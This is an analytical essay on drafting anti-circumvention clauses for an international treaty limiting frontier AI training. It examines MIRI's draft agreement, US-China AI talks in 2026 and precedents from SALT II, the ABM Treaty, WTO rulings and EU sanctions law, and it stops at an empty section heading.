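# Anti-circumvention clauses for AI treaties: allies, proxies, transfers and split training

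## What AI agreements would limit, and four ways round them

An anti-circumvention clause is treaty text that forbids a state from getting around a limit by means the limit does not mention. Arms control and trade treaties contain such clauses because a party can obey the wording of a ban while an ally, a contractor or a customer does the forbidden work. A treaty on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, would have the same weakness. No treaty limiting the training of those models is in force, but several drafts exist, and the most detailed is precise enough to show what governments would restrict and where the work could go instead.

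That draft appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California. MIRI believes that an artificial superintelligence, a system substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would most likely cause a catastrophe if anyone built it with present methods. The draft would halt progress toward such a system and leave existing AI in use. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a forerunner in 2023, a treaty that would set a global cap on training computation.

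### FLOP, chips and weights

During training, a developer's computers repeatedly adjust a model until it performs well on example data. The result is a long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model behaves. Large models have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model without repeating the original training. At two bytes per weight, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable hard drive.

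A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the total used in training measures the size of a training run. Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24, where 10^24 is a one followed by 24 zeros. Anyone can download both models' weights. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP, starting with GPT-4, according to MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the draft.

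FLOP measure the computation used to train a model, which is an imperfect guide to what the model can do. Better algorithms and data make a training run of a given size yield a stronger model each year, so a fixed ceiling would gradually allow the models it was meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues concede this, and that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. They therefore propose a low ceiling that officials can revise, along with restrictions on research into better training methods.

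Chips make it possible to check such a ceiling. The draft uses the Nvidia H100 as its unit, a data-centre chip that performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in the number format common in training. At half that speed, 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks but would need four years to reach 10^24, which 2,000 could reach in twelve days. A developer who wants to reach 10^24 FLOP quickly therefore needs thousands of chips, and few companies supply them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC of Taiwan fabricates them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

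### The MIRI draft

The draft has fifteen articles. The United States and China would found the agreement and sit on an Executive Council that decides unanimously, and other states would join later. Beneath the council, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, monitor training and update the thresholds. In an emergency its Director-General could change a key threshold alone, for up to thirty days. The main limits are these:

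| Activity | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Training run below 10^22 FLOP | No report, no approval |
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | The developer reports its code, data and estimated FLOP; US and Chinese inspectors must both approve; the technical body monitors the run and can pause it |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |
| Any training above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Linked chips above 16 H100-equivalents | The state must bring them into a monitored facility |

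Post-training is the further training of an existing model. Its separate, lower ceiling seems designed for models that predate the treaty, since a developer could otherwise train one of them further with almost 10^24 FLOP. The technical body could authorise some specialised runs, such as those for narrow medical or safety purposes.

The draft would require states to consolidate all covered chip clusters, not just declare them, in facilities few enough and accessible enough for inspectors to monitor. A covered chip cluster is a set of linked AI chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, which is roughly the equipment of a well-funded university laboratory and cost about half a million dollars in 2025. A facility would have to shut down if inspectors could not verify what its chips were doing. Further articles set rules for transferring chips, create a procedure for complaints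 between parties, and restrict research, including research into training spread over many sites. A state that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI do not expect governments to adopt all this soon. They write that the political will does not yet exist, and they list the drawbacks: lost benefits from AI, the end of the American lead, and the risk that inspections expose secrets. They sketch a slower path that would start with joint commitments against uses such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, followed by secure channels between officials and advance notice of major training runs. The two powers would negotiate verifiable limits on training only after these steps.

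### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

The United States and China are near the beginning of that path. In September 2026 they discussed AI for the first time within their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments made the dialogue a standing one and agreed to open a communication channel for AI-related incidents. They set the next round for November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

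Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the US-China incident channel and what each side would have to tell the other. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, opposed anything larger. He wrote in a post that "International dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance," as quoted by Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

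Neither China's nor the United States' published expectations for the November dialogue included a ceiling on training. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November China–US AI dialogue will discuss"), a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed a shared grading of risks, firm rules for reporting incidents and a larger role for other countries. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

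Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced their agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI security risks and for AI to remain under human control. Trump told NBC that both men favoured "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he said he opposed strong regulation of AI. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week later neither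 government had explained how the military pledge would work. If officials also held a separate working session of the dialogue in November, there is little public record of it.

None of these announcements contains a binding limit on training or mentions negotiating one. Even a requirement that developers meet conditions before releasing a model was still only a proposal in late November. Gilad Abiri suggested it then as the next subject for the two governments, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("The China–US AI dialogue: what to talk about next"). The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

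Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced AI chips. The new rules extend to chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power, AsiaOne reported. The US government had concluded that limiting what China could buy would be less effective if Chinese companies could use the same chips in a third country. A treaty limit on training would leave the same loophole, and the parties could not close it by ordering the third country to comply.

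### Why a treaty binds only its parties

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that codifies the rules on treaties, a treaty creates no duties or rights for an outside state without that state's consent. Article 35 adds that the state must accept any duties expressly and in writing. The United States never ratified the Convention, but it treats many of the Convention's rules as customary law, which applies even to states that have not joined the Convention.

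The MIRI draft is consistent with this. Its first article forbids parties from developing superintelligence or letting others within their jurisdiction work towards it. It does not require them to impose the ban on non-parties, although they must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to that end, in wording that MIRI quotes. But the plan depends on what non-parties do. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a US–Chinese agreement without enforcement elsewhere would hold for perhaps a couple of years before the next closest actor caught up. They would offer other states security benefits and access to computing to join, and use sanctions to press those that were reluctant. As a last resort, the draft lets parties take narrow cyber or military action against facilities where someone is developing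 superintelligence.

Those remedies all act on the outsider. Persuasion and sanctions can take years, while four thousand H100s could complete a training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's in a little over three weeks. Using force against a single data centre would be drastic, especially in a friendly country. An anti-circumvention clause instead acts on the party that sends the work abroad, which has signed the treaty and is bound by it.

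Another gap arises because treaties bind states, but companies do most frontier training. Each party therefore has to promise to control what companies do "within its jurisdiction". Lawyers can read that phrase narrowly, to cover only what happens on the party's territory. They can also read it to include companies registered there, wherever their computers are, since international law generally allows a state to regulate its own nationals abroad. If the treaty doesn't specify which reading applies, those who gain most from the narrow one can choose it.

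### One case with four routes

Suppose States A and B have signed a treaty with one operative sentence: no party shall conduct, or permit on its territory, a training run above 10^24 FLOP. State H, an ally of A, has not joined. A company in A wants to train a model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the limit.

The company can rent a data centre in H. Its engineers log in from A, train the model on the chips in H, and then either copy the weights home or leave them in H and sell access over the internet. No forbidden run has taken place on A's territory. The wide reading of jurisdiction would have closed this route if the drafters had chosen it.

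Even the wide reading might not stop the company in A from paying a firm in H to train the model. The firm would train it in its own name, on its own chips, and hand over the weights under a contract, so the company would formally have only bought a model. Whether the law should still treat the company as having trained it depends on who chose the design, who supplied the money and know-how, and who controls the result.

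The company can instead send developers in H the means to train a model. A shipment of chips lets them do a training run they could not otherwise have done. A copy of an existing model's weights gives them a head start, because they can build on training that someone else has already done. In either case A has exported goods or data, and the bare limit does not cover exports.

The company can split the run without a foreign partner. It divides its 4 × 10^24 FLOP into five parts of 8 × 10^23, each below the limit. Engineers save the weights at the end of each part and start the next part from them. The company could also spread parts of the work over several sites or subsidiaries. The treaty does not define a run, so it is unclear whether this counts as one run or five.

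B is in much the same position each time. The model exists, A's company or A's ally has it, and B cannot point to a treaty provision that A has broken. B can accuse A of bad faith, which A will deny. It can also leave the treaty, or look for an H of its own.

Drafters have three main tools against circumvention. A general clause forbids a party to evade the limit by any route, with words such as "in any other manner". A list of named acts forbids only specified conduct, such as transferring, hosting or funding. A ban on conflicting obligations bars a party from taking on international commitments that clash with the treaty, such as a pact in which A agrees to supply H with chips for a training run above the ceiling.

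## The case for a general clause

A general clause can be a single sentence. States A and B could agree that "no party shall circumvent the limit in this treaty, through any other state or company or in any other manner." B would then have a provision to cite when A's company trains its model in State H, even if nobody thought of that route before the treaty was signed.

### Routes that drafters miss

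Negotiators often fail to predict which routes around a treaty will matter. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which included a cap on launchers for long-range ballistic missiles. Within a month or so the Pentagon proposed a long-range cruise missile, a small pilotless jet that flies low to avoid radar. The negotiators had barely discussed such weapons. *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control* (Huisken, 1980) describes the dispute that followed. When the two governments agreed the outline of a second treaty at Vladivostok in November 1974, they talked about air-launched missiles. The Soviet side took this to include cruise missiles, but Henry Kissinger, the American Secretary of State, said he had not meant them. President Jimmy Carter later explained that the capability of cruise missiles "was not well-understood"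 at the time.

AI developers change their methods faster than weapons designers do. Between Miotti and Wasil's proposal in 2023 and the MIRI draft in 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek showed how much a finished model's reasoning improves when developers train it further by rewarding correct answers. The MIRI draft has a separate ceiling for such post-training.

Distillation is another route that a drafter could easily leave off a list. A developer in H trains a large model and sells access to it. A's company trains a smaller model on the large model's answers, and the smaller model picks up much of the larger one's ability. The company has imported no chips or weights, and its own training run can stay below 10^24 FLOP.

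Amending the treaty each time would be slow. The second SALT treaty took more than six years to negotiate, and any amendment would have needed the same approval as the original, which in the United States means a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The technical body in the MIRI draft could lower a threshold much faster, but a lower threshold doesn't help if the rule doesn't cover the conduct at all.

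A closed list also lets an evader argue that anything not listed is allowed, because lawyers often infer that the drafters of a list meant to leave everything else unrestricted. If a treaty bans hosting forbidden runs and exporting chips for them, A can argue that buying a finished model is lawful. The argument is stronger if the negotiating record shows that someone raised the purchase of models and the parties left it out.

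Article 26 of the Vienna Convention obliges states to perform their treaties in good faith, but the International Court of Justice held in 1988, in a case between Nicaragua and Honduras, that good faith does not create an obligation where none would otherwise exist. So if A promised only to prevent large training runs on its own territory, B cannot easily use good faith to extend that promise to H. A general clause makes the wider promise explicit.

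### Two versions of the SALT II clause

The second SALT treaty, SALT II, contains the best-known clause of this kind in arms control. The negotiators started from a much wider Soviet text. It appears in square brackets, which mark language that the other side had not accepted, in the joint draft of 13 November 1975 in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions*. The final wording is Article XII of the treaty that Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in June 1979, as reproduced in The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. Both versions open with the aim of ensuring the agreement's "viability and effectiveness". They then diverge:

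| Element | Soviet proposal, 1975 | Article XII, 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| What a party promises | Not to take actions that "could lead to" the harm | "Not to circumvent" |
| The harm | Provisions "being weakened or circumvented" | Circumvention only |
| Who does the circumventing | Anyone | The party itself |
| Routes | "through a third state or third states, or in any other manner" | "through any other state or states, or in any other manner" |

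The list of routes hardly changed. The promise in front of it did.

Under the words "could lead to", a party could break the agreement just by creating a risk. If A sold H enough chips for a run above the limit, B could complain on the day of the sale, before any training began. Under Article XII, B would have to show that A was actually circumventing the treaty.

Without "weakened", the clause no longer covers conduct that makes a limit less valuable but does not evade it. Suppose A helps developers in H to train a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP. The run is below the limit, and a similar run in A would be lawful. B might still object that the treaty is worth less to it if A's allies are catching up so quickly. B would have had a case under the Soviet wording but has almost none under Article XII.

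The change of verb matters most for allies. Under the 1975 text, a party can be responsible for circumvention that follows from its action, even if somebody else does the circumventing. A would be responsible if a firm in H used A's chips for a forbidden run entirely on the firm's own initiative. Under the 1979 text, the party itself must do the circumventing, although it may do so through another state. B therefore has to show that A was connected to what happened in H by more than the presence of A's goods.

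The Soviet Union wanted the wide version because of American forces and allies in Europe. The Soviet delegation presented revised language in August 1975, and its chief, Vladimir Semenov, also asked the United States to declare that it would reduce its nuclear systems stationed within reach of Soviet territory. American officials proposed to delete both the clause and a separate Soviet article against transferring weapons, and to postpone both subjects.

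### Why European allies were afraid

In 1977 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could carry three nuclear warheads more than 3,000 miles. According to Huisken, many officials in the United States and other NATO countries saw ground-launched cruise missiles as a good answer to it. SALT II threatened that plan in two ways. A temporary protocol, which the negotiators expected to last three years, would ban the deployment of ground- and sea-launched cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres. The Soviet Union also wanted the treaty itself to bar the United States from sharing the technology.

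The Heritage Foundation's *European Reactions to SALT II* (1979) reported that allied governments doubted the temporary limits would expire. They expected Moscow to demand an extension as a condition of the next round of talks. In December 1977 Harold Brown, the US Secretary of Defense, assured NATO ministers that the United States had not committed to withholding cruise missile technology from them.

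By then Washington had a fallback, which was to refuse a specific ban on transfers but offer a general formula instead. In October 1977 Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, wrote in *Instructions for the US SALT Delegation* that the United States could add the phrase about other states and "any other manner" to its own, shorter text. American officials treated the phrase as sensitive for the alliance. In November, *Instructions for the SALT Delegation* (Brzezinski, 1977) told the delegation not to mention the fallback to the Soviet side until the United States had held initial talks with its three main European allies. A note to Brzezinski (1978), in *Instructions to the SALT Delegation*, records that the White House committee on SALT decided in January to consult the NATO allies on it.

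The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, accepted the fallback in Moscow on 20 April 1978. He also argued that the two sides had to agree on what the words meant. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance replied that "the language speaks for itself" and that the United States would not circumvent the agreement, according to his *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State*.

The negotiators agreed on the clause by leaving its meaning open. The Soviet government reportedly held that any transfer of cruise missiles or their technology would be circumvention, and the American government denied it. In a passage the Heritage Foundation quoted, Paul Nitze, a former SALT negotiator who opposed the treaty, said the clause would probably ban significant transfers of the weapons the treaty limited, but he could not tell how far it covered components and technology.

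An ally such as H would have similar worries about an AI treaty. Its universities and companies may depend on chips, cloud services and models from A, and a clause without a definition would let B object to A supplying any of these.

### Purpose, effect or both

Article XII does not define circumvention. An AI treaty could define it in three ways. Under a purpose test, B must show that someone chose a route in order to avoid the limit. Under an effect test, motive is irrelevant, and B must show that the conduct brought about what the limit exists to prevent, which here is a model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, with A's help or for A's benefit. A combined test requires B to prove both purpose and effect.

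The rented data centre in H meets the effect test as soon as the run passes 10^24 FLOP. Purpose is harder to prove, because the company can point to cheap electricity in H or a shortage of chips at home. Dates might help B, since the electricity explanation would be less believable if the company had reserved a site in A and moved the run to H a month after the treaty was signed. But the company is not a party to the treaty, and its motive is not necessarily A's, so B would also need evidence that officials in A wanted the run to go abroad, or knew about it and let it happen.

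An effect test needs some idea of cause, as the purchased model shows. Suppose a firm in H trains a model for its own customers, and A's company becomes one of them. The company now has a model it could not lawfully have trained, but it would be strange to call the purchase circumvention, because the firm would have trained the model anyway. If A's company had instead specified the size of the run and paid for it in advance, the contract would be good evidence of both cause and purpose.

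An effect test can treat an innocent export as a breach. A cloud company in H might buy 4,000 H100s from A for ordinary business customers, then rent them two years later to a developer whose training run exceeds the limit. If effect alone is enough, A is in breach because of a sale that nobody in A could have connected with the run. A purpose test or a combined test would clear A, but it would also clear a minister in A who suspects what the chips are for and deliberately avoids asking.

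B has an easier case with the company that splits its run into five. Engineers routinely save a model's weights during training, but they have no technical reason to end a run at 8 × 10^23 FLOP five times in succession. The pattern is evidence of purpose, and the total of 4 × 10^24 FLOP proves the effect. The two tests give different results if a company trains a model with 8 × 10^23 FLOP, sells it for a year, and only then decides to give it the same amount of training again. The new total of 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP would breach the limit under an effect test but not under a purpose test.

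When the treaty limit is a number, effect is a better starting point than purpose. Inspectors can estimate how much computation went into a model, but they can rarely establish why a foreign government approved something. To protect ordinary trade, drafters could also require that A contributed substantially to the forbidden result and went ahead knowing it might happen. Knowledge of that risk is easier for B to prove than purpose, and requiring it would not excuse a minister who avoids asking questions.

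### "By any means" in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft already contains a phrase that looks like a general clause. Article I forbids parties to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence (ASI) "by any means", or to "seek to" do so. This wording is from the version on the website If Anyone Builds It, the companion to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI.

The phrase covers a broad range of techniques. It would apply to a developer who built a superintelligence with very little computation, even if every run stayed below the thresholds. But it applies to superintelligence, not to the thresholds. A's company wants a model with about as much training as DeepSeek-R1, which is plainly not a superintelligence. It could train that model in H, or in five pieces at home, without violating the ban on superintelligence.

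Another obligation in Article I comes closer. Parties may neither carry out nor "permit" any activities which "materially advance toward ASI as described in this Treaty". This is an effect test, and "permit" extends it to companies as well as governments. But the phrase "as described in this Treaty" is ambiguous. If it refers to the activities, the obligation covers only those that later articles describe, and an unlisted route stays open. If it refers to ASI, B can invoke the obligation against any route but must prove that the run was a material advance, which would be hard for a model no larger than ones anybody can already download.

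Article I would also deny non-parties the chips that could lead to superintelligence without supervision. H has not consented to that rule, so in practice enforcing it depends on parties refusing to supply H.

"By any means" therefore works well against unexpected ways of building a superintelligence but poorly against evasion of the limits on training and chips that are supposed to keep everyone far from building one. The drafters could close most of this gap by adding a sentence that forbids parties to circumvent those limits through another state, a company or any other route.

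### Is the wording too vague?

Critics can fairly say that nobody knows in advance what "in any other manner" forbids, and Gromyko's unanswered question supports them. But lawmakers elsewhere have written similarly open clauses, and judges or legal experts have worked out what a complainant must prove under them.

Article 10 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Agriculture protects numerical limits, which makes it a close match for a FLOP ceiling. WTO members accepted caps on their spending on the farm export subsidies listed in Article 9, and on the quantities they subsidise. Under Article 10, a member may not use any other export subsidy in a way that results in, or "threatens to lead to", circumvention of its commitments. The complaining government has to prove that an unlisted export subsidy exists and that it has, or threatens to have, this effect, but does not have to prove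 a motive.

The WTO's Appellate Body applied the article in *US – FSC* in 2000. American exporters could avoid tax on part of their income from foreign sales by routing the sales through subsidiaries called foreign sales corporations. The tax break was not on the list in Article 9, but exporters had a legal right to it for any quantity of farm goods, so they could keep claiming it after the United States had used up its permitted subsidies. The Appellate Body ruled that this at least threatened to lead to circumvention. The European Communities, which had brought the case, did not have to show that circumvention had occurred.

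*US – Upland Cotton* (2005) limited what counts as a threat of circumvention. Brazil challenged American credit guarantees, which protected lenders if foreign buyers of American crops failed to pay. The WTO panel found actual circumvention for cotton, rice and several other products. Brazil also argued that the guarantees threatened circumvention for other products, but lost on that point. The Appellate Body held that a threat means circumvention is likely, and that Article 10 does not require governments to take precautions that rule it out entirely. A drafter could use this standard as a middle position between the two SALT texts. It is stricter than a ban on circumvention alone, but does not make every conceivable risk a breach.

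The WTO's test would work well in an AI treaty. If A offered its companies unlimited subsidies for training abroad, B could make much the same argument that succeeded against the American tax break. WTO panels could also rule against the United States over its objections, but a treaty between two nuclear powers is unlikely to give anyone that authority. Even at the WTO, that authority proved fragile. The United States blocked appointments to the Appellate Body until, in December 2019, the body had too few members to hear new appeals.

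The European Union's sanctions on Russia show how a general clause can define the knowledge it requires. Article 12 of Regulation 833/2014 prohibits taking part "knowingly and intentionally" in activities whose "object or effect" is to circumvent the sanctions. In *Afrasiabi* (2011), a German case about a furnace supplied to Iran, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the same words in earlier sanctions. It held that a person acts knowingly and intentionally if they are aware that taking part may have the forbidden effect and accept that possibility. The EU added this explanation to Article 12 in June 2024.

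The standard would cover a minister who deliberately avoids asking. For example, B could warn A in writing that a particular data centre in H was preparing a training run above the limit, using chips from A. If A kept supplying the data centre without investigating, it could hardly claim to have been unaware of the risk.

Article 12 applies to people and companies, and national courts enforce it. An AI treaty could use the same approach without an international court if each party promised to enact the same offence at home. A's prosecutors could then charge A's company for renting the data centre in H. This would help B much less if A's government had encouraged the company to go there.

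Article 61 of the International Law Commission's 2011 articles on the responsibility of international organisations covers a state that gets round one of its obligations by using an organisation to which it belongs. The commission is a United Nations body of legal experts, and its articles are not a treaty. A complainant must prove that the organisation has competence over the subject, that the state took advantage of this and caused the organisation to act, and that the act would have been a breach if the state had done it. The commission explains in its commentary that "circumvention" implies an intention to avoid the obligation, so an unintended result does not count.

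Suppose A and H set up a joint AI institute as an international organisation, and A uses its money and votes to have the institute train the model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Under Article 61, A could be responsible even though the institute never joined the treaty and broke no rule that applied to it. The article does not cover the rented data centre, because H is a state and not an organisation. But drafters could extend the same reasoning to states, making A responsible for what it causes H to do if A would have been in breach by doing it at home. This places no duty on H, so it respects the rule that treaties do not bind outsiders. The drawback is the requirement of intention, which would leave B with the problems of a purpose test.

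SALT II had no court to settle disputes. Under Article XVII, the two governments were to discuss compliance, including "ambiguous" situations, in a Standing Consultative Commission, where neither could overrule the other. Article XII never became legally binding, because the United States did not ratify SALT II after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both governments said they would still observe the treaty's limits, but President Ronald Reagan ended the American commitment in 1986, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*.

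A and B would probably have to manage without a court too. They could agree on a method for counting FLOP and let a technical body do the arithmetic, which would settle many questions of effect. What A knew and how much it contributed would remain open to dispute. The parties could narrow that dispute by agreeing before signature that certain facts count as proof, such as a payment for a specified run or continued deliveries after a written warning.

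## The case for a list of named acts

If A and B named the acts they want to stop, they could avoid much of the argument about what A knew or intended. A would promise, for example, not to pay for a training run above the ceiling or supply chips for one. B could then complain as soon as A did either, without having to show that it amounted to circumvention.

### What naming an act achieves

A cloud company in A can check an order from H against a list of named acts. Under a general clause, its lawyers would have to guess how a foreign government might interpret "in any other manner", and a cautious company might turn away lawful customers.

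Inspectors also need to know what to look for. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) studies how governments could check that nobody is doing forbidden research, but takes no position on which research to forbid. According to MIRI, the paper covers more than 20 methods, including international search warrants and automated reviews that involve a person only when necessary. Nobody can program such a review until someone defines the forbidden research.

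Legislatures also need a list of named acts. Article IX of the MIRI draft would require each party to penalise people and organisations that conduct restricted research, and to change its laws if necessary. The EU's sanctions show that a broad offence of circumvention is possible, but prosecutors must prove what the accused was aware of. They have less to prove if the offence is exporting more than 16 H100s without a licence. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) expect US courts to uphold or strike down limits on AI models and research largely according to how specific they are.

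A list of named acts also makes accusations easier to test. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972, limited defences against long-range missiles. It allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, hundreds of kilometres inside the Soviet border. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space, but anyone with a satellite could see its position and the direction it faced. American instructions for the treaty's third five-year review, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*, made dismantling the radar a main objective. Even with such a clear rule, it took six years, until 1989, for the Soviet government to admit the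 violation and agree to take the radar down.

### Two arms control models

Article IX of the ABM Treaty names two acts. Neither party may transfer ABM systems or their components to other states, or deploy them outside its own territory. The treaty lists the components as interceptor missiles, launchers and radars, so each government knew which exports it was giving up. An agreed statement, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), extends the article to technical descriptions and blueprints "specially worked out" for building such systems. The qualification protects ordinary engineering. An American could still teach an ally's engineers about radar, but the United States could not give them the plans for an ABM radar.

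An AI treaty could copy this almost word for word, replacing ABM systems with covered chip clusters, and blueprints with training code written for a run above the ceiling. A could then neither ship a cluster to H nor install one there for its own use. But A's company could still rent chips that H already owned, or pay a firm in H to do the training, because Article IX does not cover money or services.

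The Soviet Union proposed a wider article for SALT II. In the joint draft of November 1975 held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, each party promises not to transfer strategic offensive arms to other states. It also promises not to assist in their development, "in particular" by transferring components, technical descriptions or blueprints. The words "in particular" make these items examples, so the ban would also have covered assistance such as money and visiting engineers. A party that gave an ally its flight-test data could not have defended itself by saying the article did not list such data.

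The United States had prepared its objection three years earlier. In April 1972, according to FAS, its delegation stated that Article IX of the ABM Treaty set no precedent for offensive arms, whose transfer was "a far more complex issue". Neither superpower was supplying its allies with ABM systems, so they gave up little by promising not to transfer them. But British submarines carried American Polaris missiles, and the Soviet article would have stopped the United States from supplying more. SALT II as signed has no article on transfers. AI chips are more like Polaris than ABM systems, since companies already sell them worldwide.

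### The verbs in the MIRI draft

Article VIII(4) of the MIRI draft names more acts than either arms control text. It says parties must not "assist, encourage, or share" prohibited research, which is close to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's "assist, encourage, or induce". It gives eight examples: funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing, providing controlled tools or chips, and facilitating collaboration. The list begins with "including", so other kinds of assistance also count.

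The object of the ban is narrower, covering only research that the technical body has classed as prohibited. The draft names four kinds of research that the body can control or prohibit: major improvements in training methods, training done outside monitored facilities or designed to evade the thresholds, chip manufacture, and the design of better chips.

Scher and colleagues chose so many verbs because research can cross borders. Their example is a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. If the treaty banned only "conducting" research, each government could say the research happened elsewhere. But Article VIII(4) binds "Parties", and the company in the example is not a party. Another paragraph obliges each state to stop prohibited research within its jurisdiction, but not to stop its companies from funding such research abroad. The drafters could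 close this gap by extending Article VIII(4) to everyone within a party's jurisdiction.

### Help with training by a non-party

Article VIII(4) would probably not apply to the run in H, because a firm that trains a model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP by well-known methods is not doing prohibited research. B could invoke the article if the firm developed much better methods along the way. Article IV, which limits training, forbids a party to conduct a run above the ceiling or permit one within its jurisdiction, but it does not forbid helping someone else conduct one. So if A's government paid a firm in H for the run, B would have to rely on other parts of the draft.

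B could rely on Article II, which presumes that unauthorised AI development that violates Article IV's limits is aimed at superintelligence. B would then not have to prove what the run was for. But A could reply that H never accepted those limits and so cannot violate them. Article I also forbids A to impede other parties' reasonable measures against the development of superintelligence in non-party states. If B was already pressing H to cancel the run, B could argue that A's payments impeded that effort.

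The draft relies mainly on keeping chips away from non-parties. MIRI argues that an agreement can work without every country joining if its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. These controls would not stop H from using chips it had bought before the treaty.

A more direct solution would be to repeat the eight verbs in Article IV and apply them to training above the ceiling, wherever it takes place. The table shows what each verb could then cover, if the ban extended to companies:

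| Named act | Conduct in the running case | Innocent conduct within the same words |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | A's company pays in advance for the run in H | A pension fund in A owns shares in H's largest cloud company |
| Procuring | The company orders a model of a specified size | A hospital subscribes to a finished model |
| Hosting | A subsidiary of A's company operates the data centre in H | A cloud provider cannot see what its customers are computing |
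| Supervising | Engineers log in from A and direct the run | A safety auditor monitors the run |
| Teaching | The company's staff train H's engineers to link thousands of chips | A university course admits students from H |
| Publishing | The company posts its training code for H's developers | A journal prints an article on training methods |
| Providing controlled tools or chips | A exporter ships H100s to the firm in H | A exporter sells chips for office software, and the buyer later rents them to the firm |
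| Facilitating collaboration | A's government brings the company and the firm together | A conference organiser introduces two researchers |

Supervising is the easiest of these verbs to defend, because someone who directs a training run almost certainly knows its size. The auditor needs only a short exception. The case for funding and procuring depends on how specific the payment is. A contract for a run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP is good evidence of knowledge, whereas a shareholding proves very little. "Procuring" is also ambiguous, because it can mean buying something or causing it to happen. The second meaning would cover the company's order but not the hospital's subscription.

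For hosting and chips, the drafters would need the same knowledge requirement as in a general clause, to protect honest suppliers. They would also need to define "controlled tools", which the draft does not do. Elsewhere in Article VIII, "controlled" describes research that parties may allow under monitoring. It's also unclear whether a copy of a model's weights is a tool, so drafters who want to cover weights should name them.

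Teaching and publishing reach far more people than the treaty needs to control. Scher and colleagues cite a common belief that frontier development depends on a group of researchers probably numbering in the hundreds. By contrast, about 4.8 million people have taken Andrew Ng's machine-learning course.

These two verbs would also be the hardest to defend in American courts. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required a licence to export encryption software such as his program, Snuffle. He argued that the rules stopped him from teaching or publishing his own work, and a federal district court agreed that his code was protected speech. The case never reached the Supreme Court, so the law remains unsettled. Mark and Scher conclude that a ban on releasing AI research would be a classic "prior restraint", in which the government forbids speech before anyone has heard it. Courts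 presume such bans unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Mark and Scher think weights probably lack this protection, because they are instructions to a machine and not a way for people to exchange ideas.

Drafters could leave teaching and publishing off a list about training with little loss, because none of the four routes depends on them. They could also borrow the ABM Treaty's qualification and forbid only instruction or code specially prepared for a training run above the ceiling.

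None of the listed acts covers a company splitting a training run within its own country. Each part stays below the ceiling, so unless the treaty adds the parts together, nobody is helping with a prohibited run. Article VIII restricts research into training methods "specifically optimized to evade" the thresholds, but splitting a run this way needs no new research.

### When a list goes out of date

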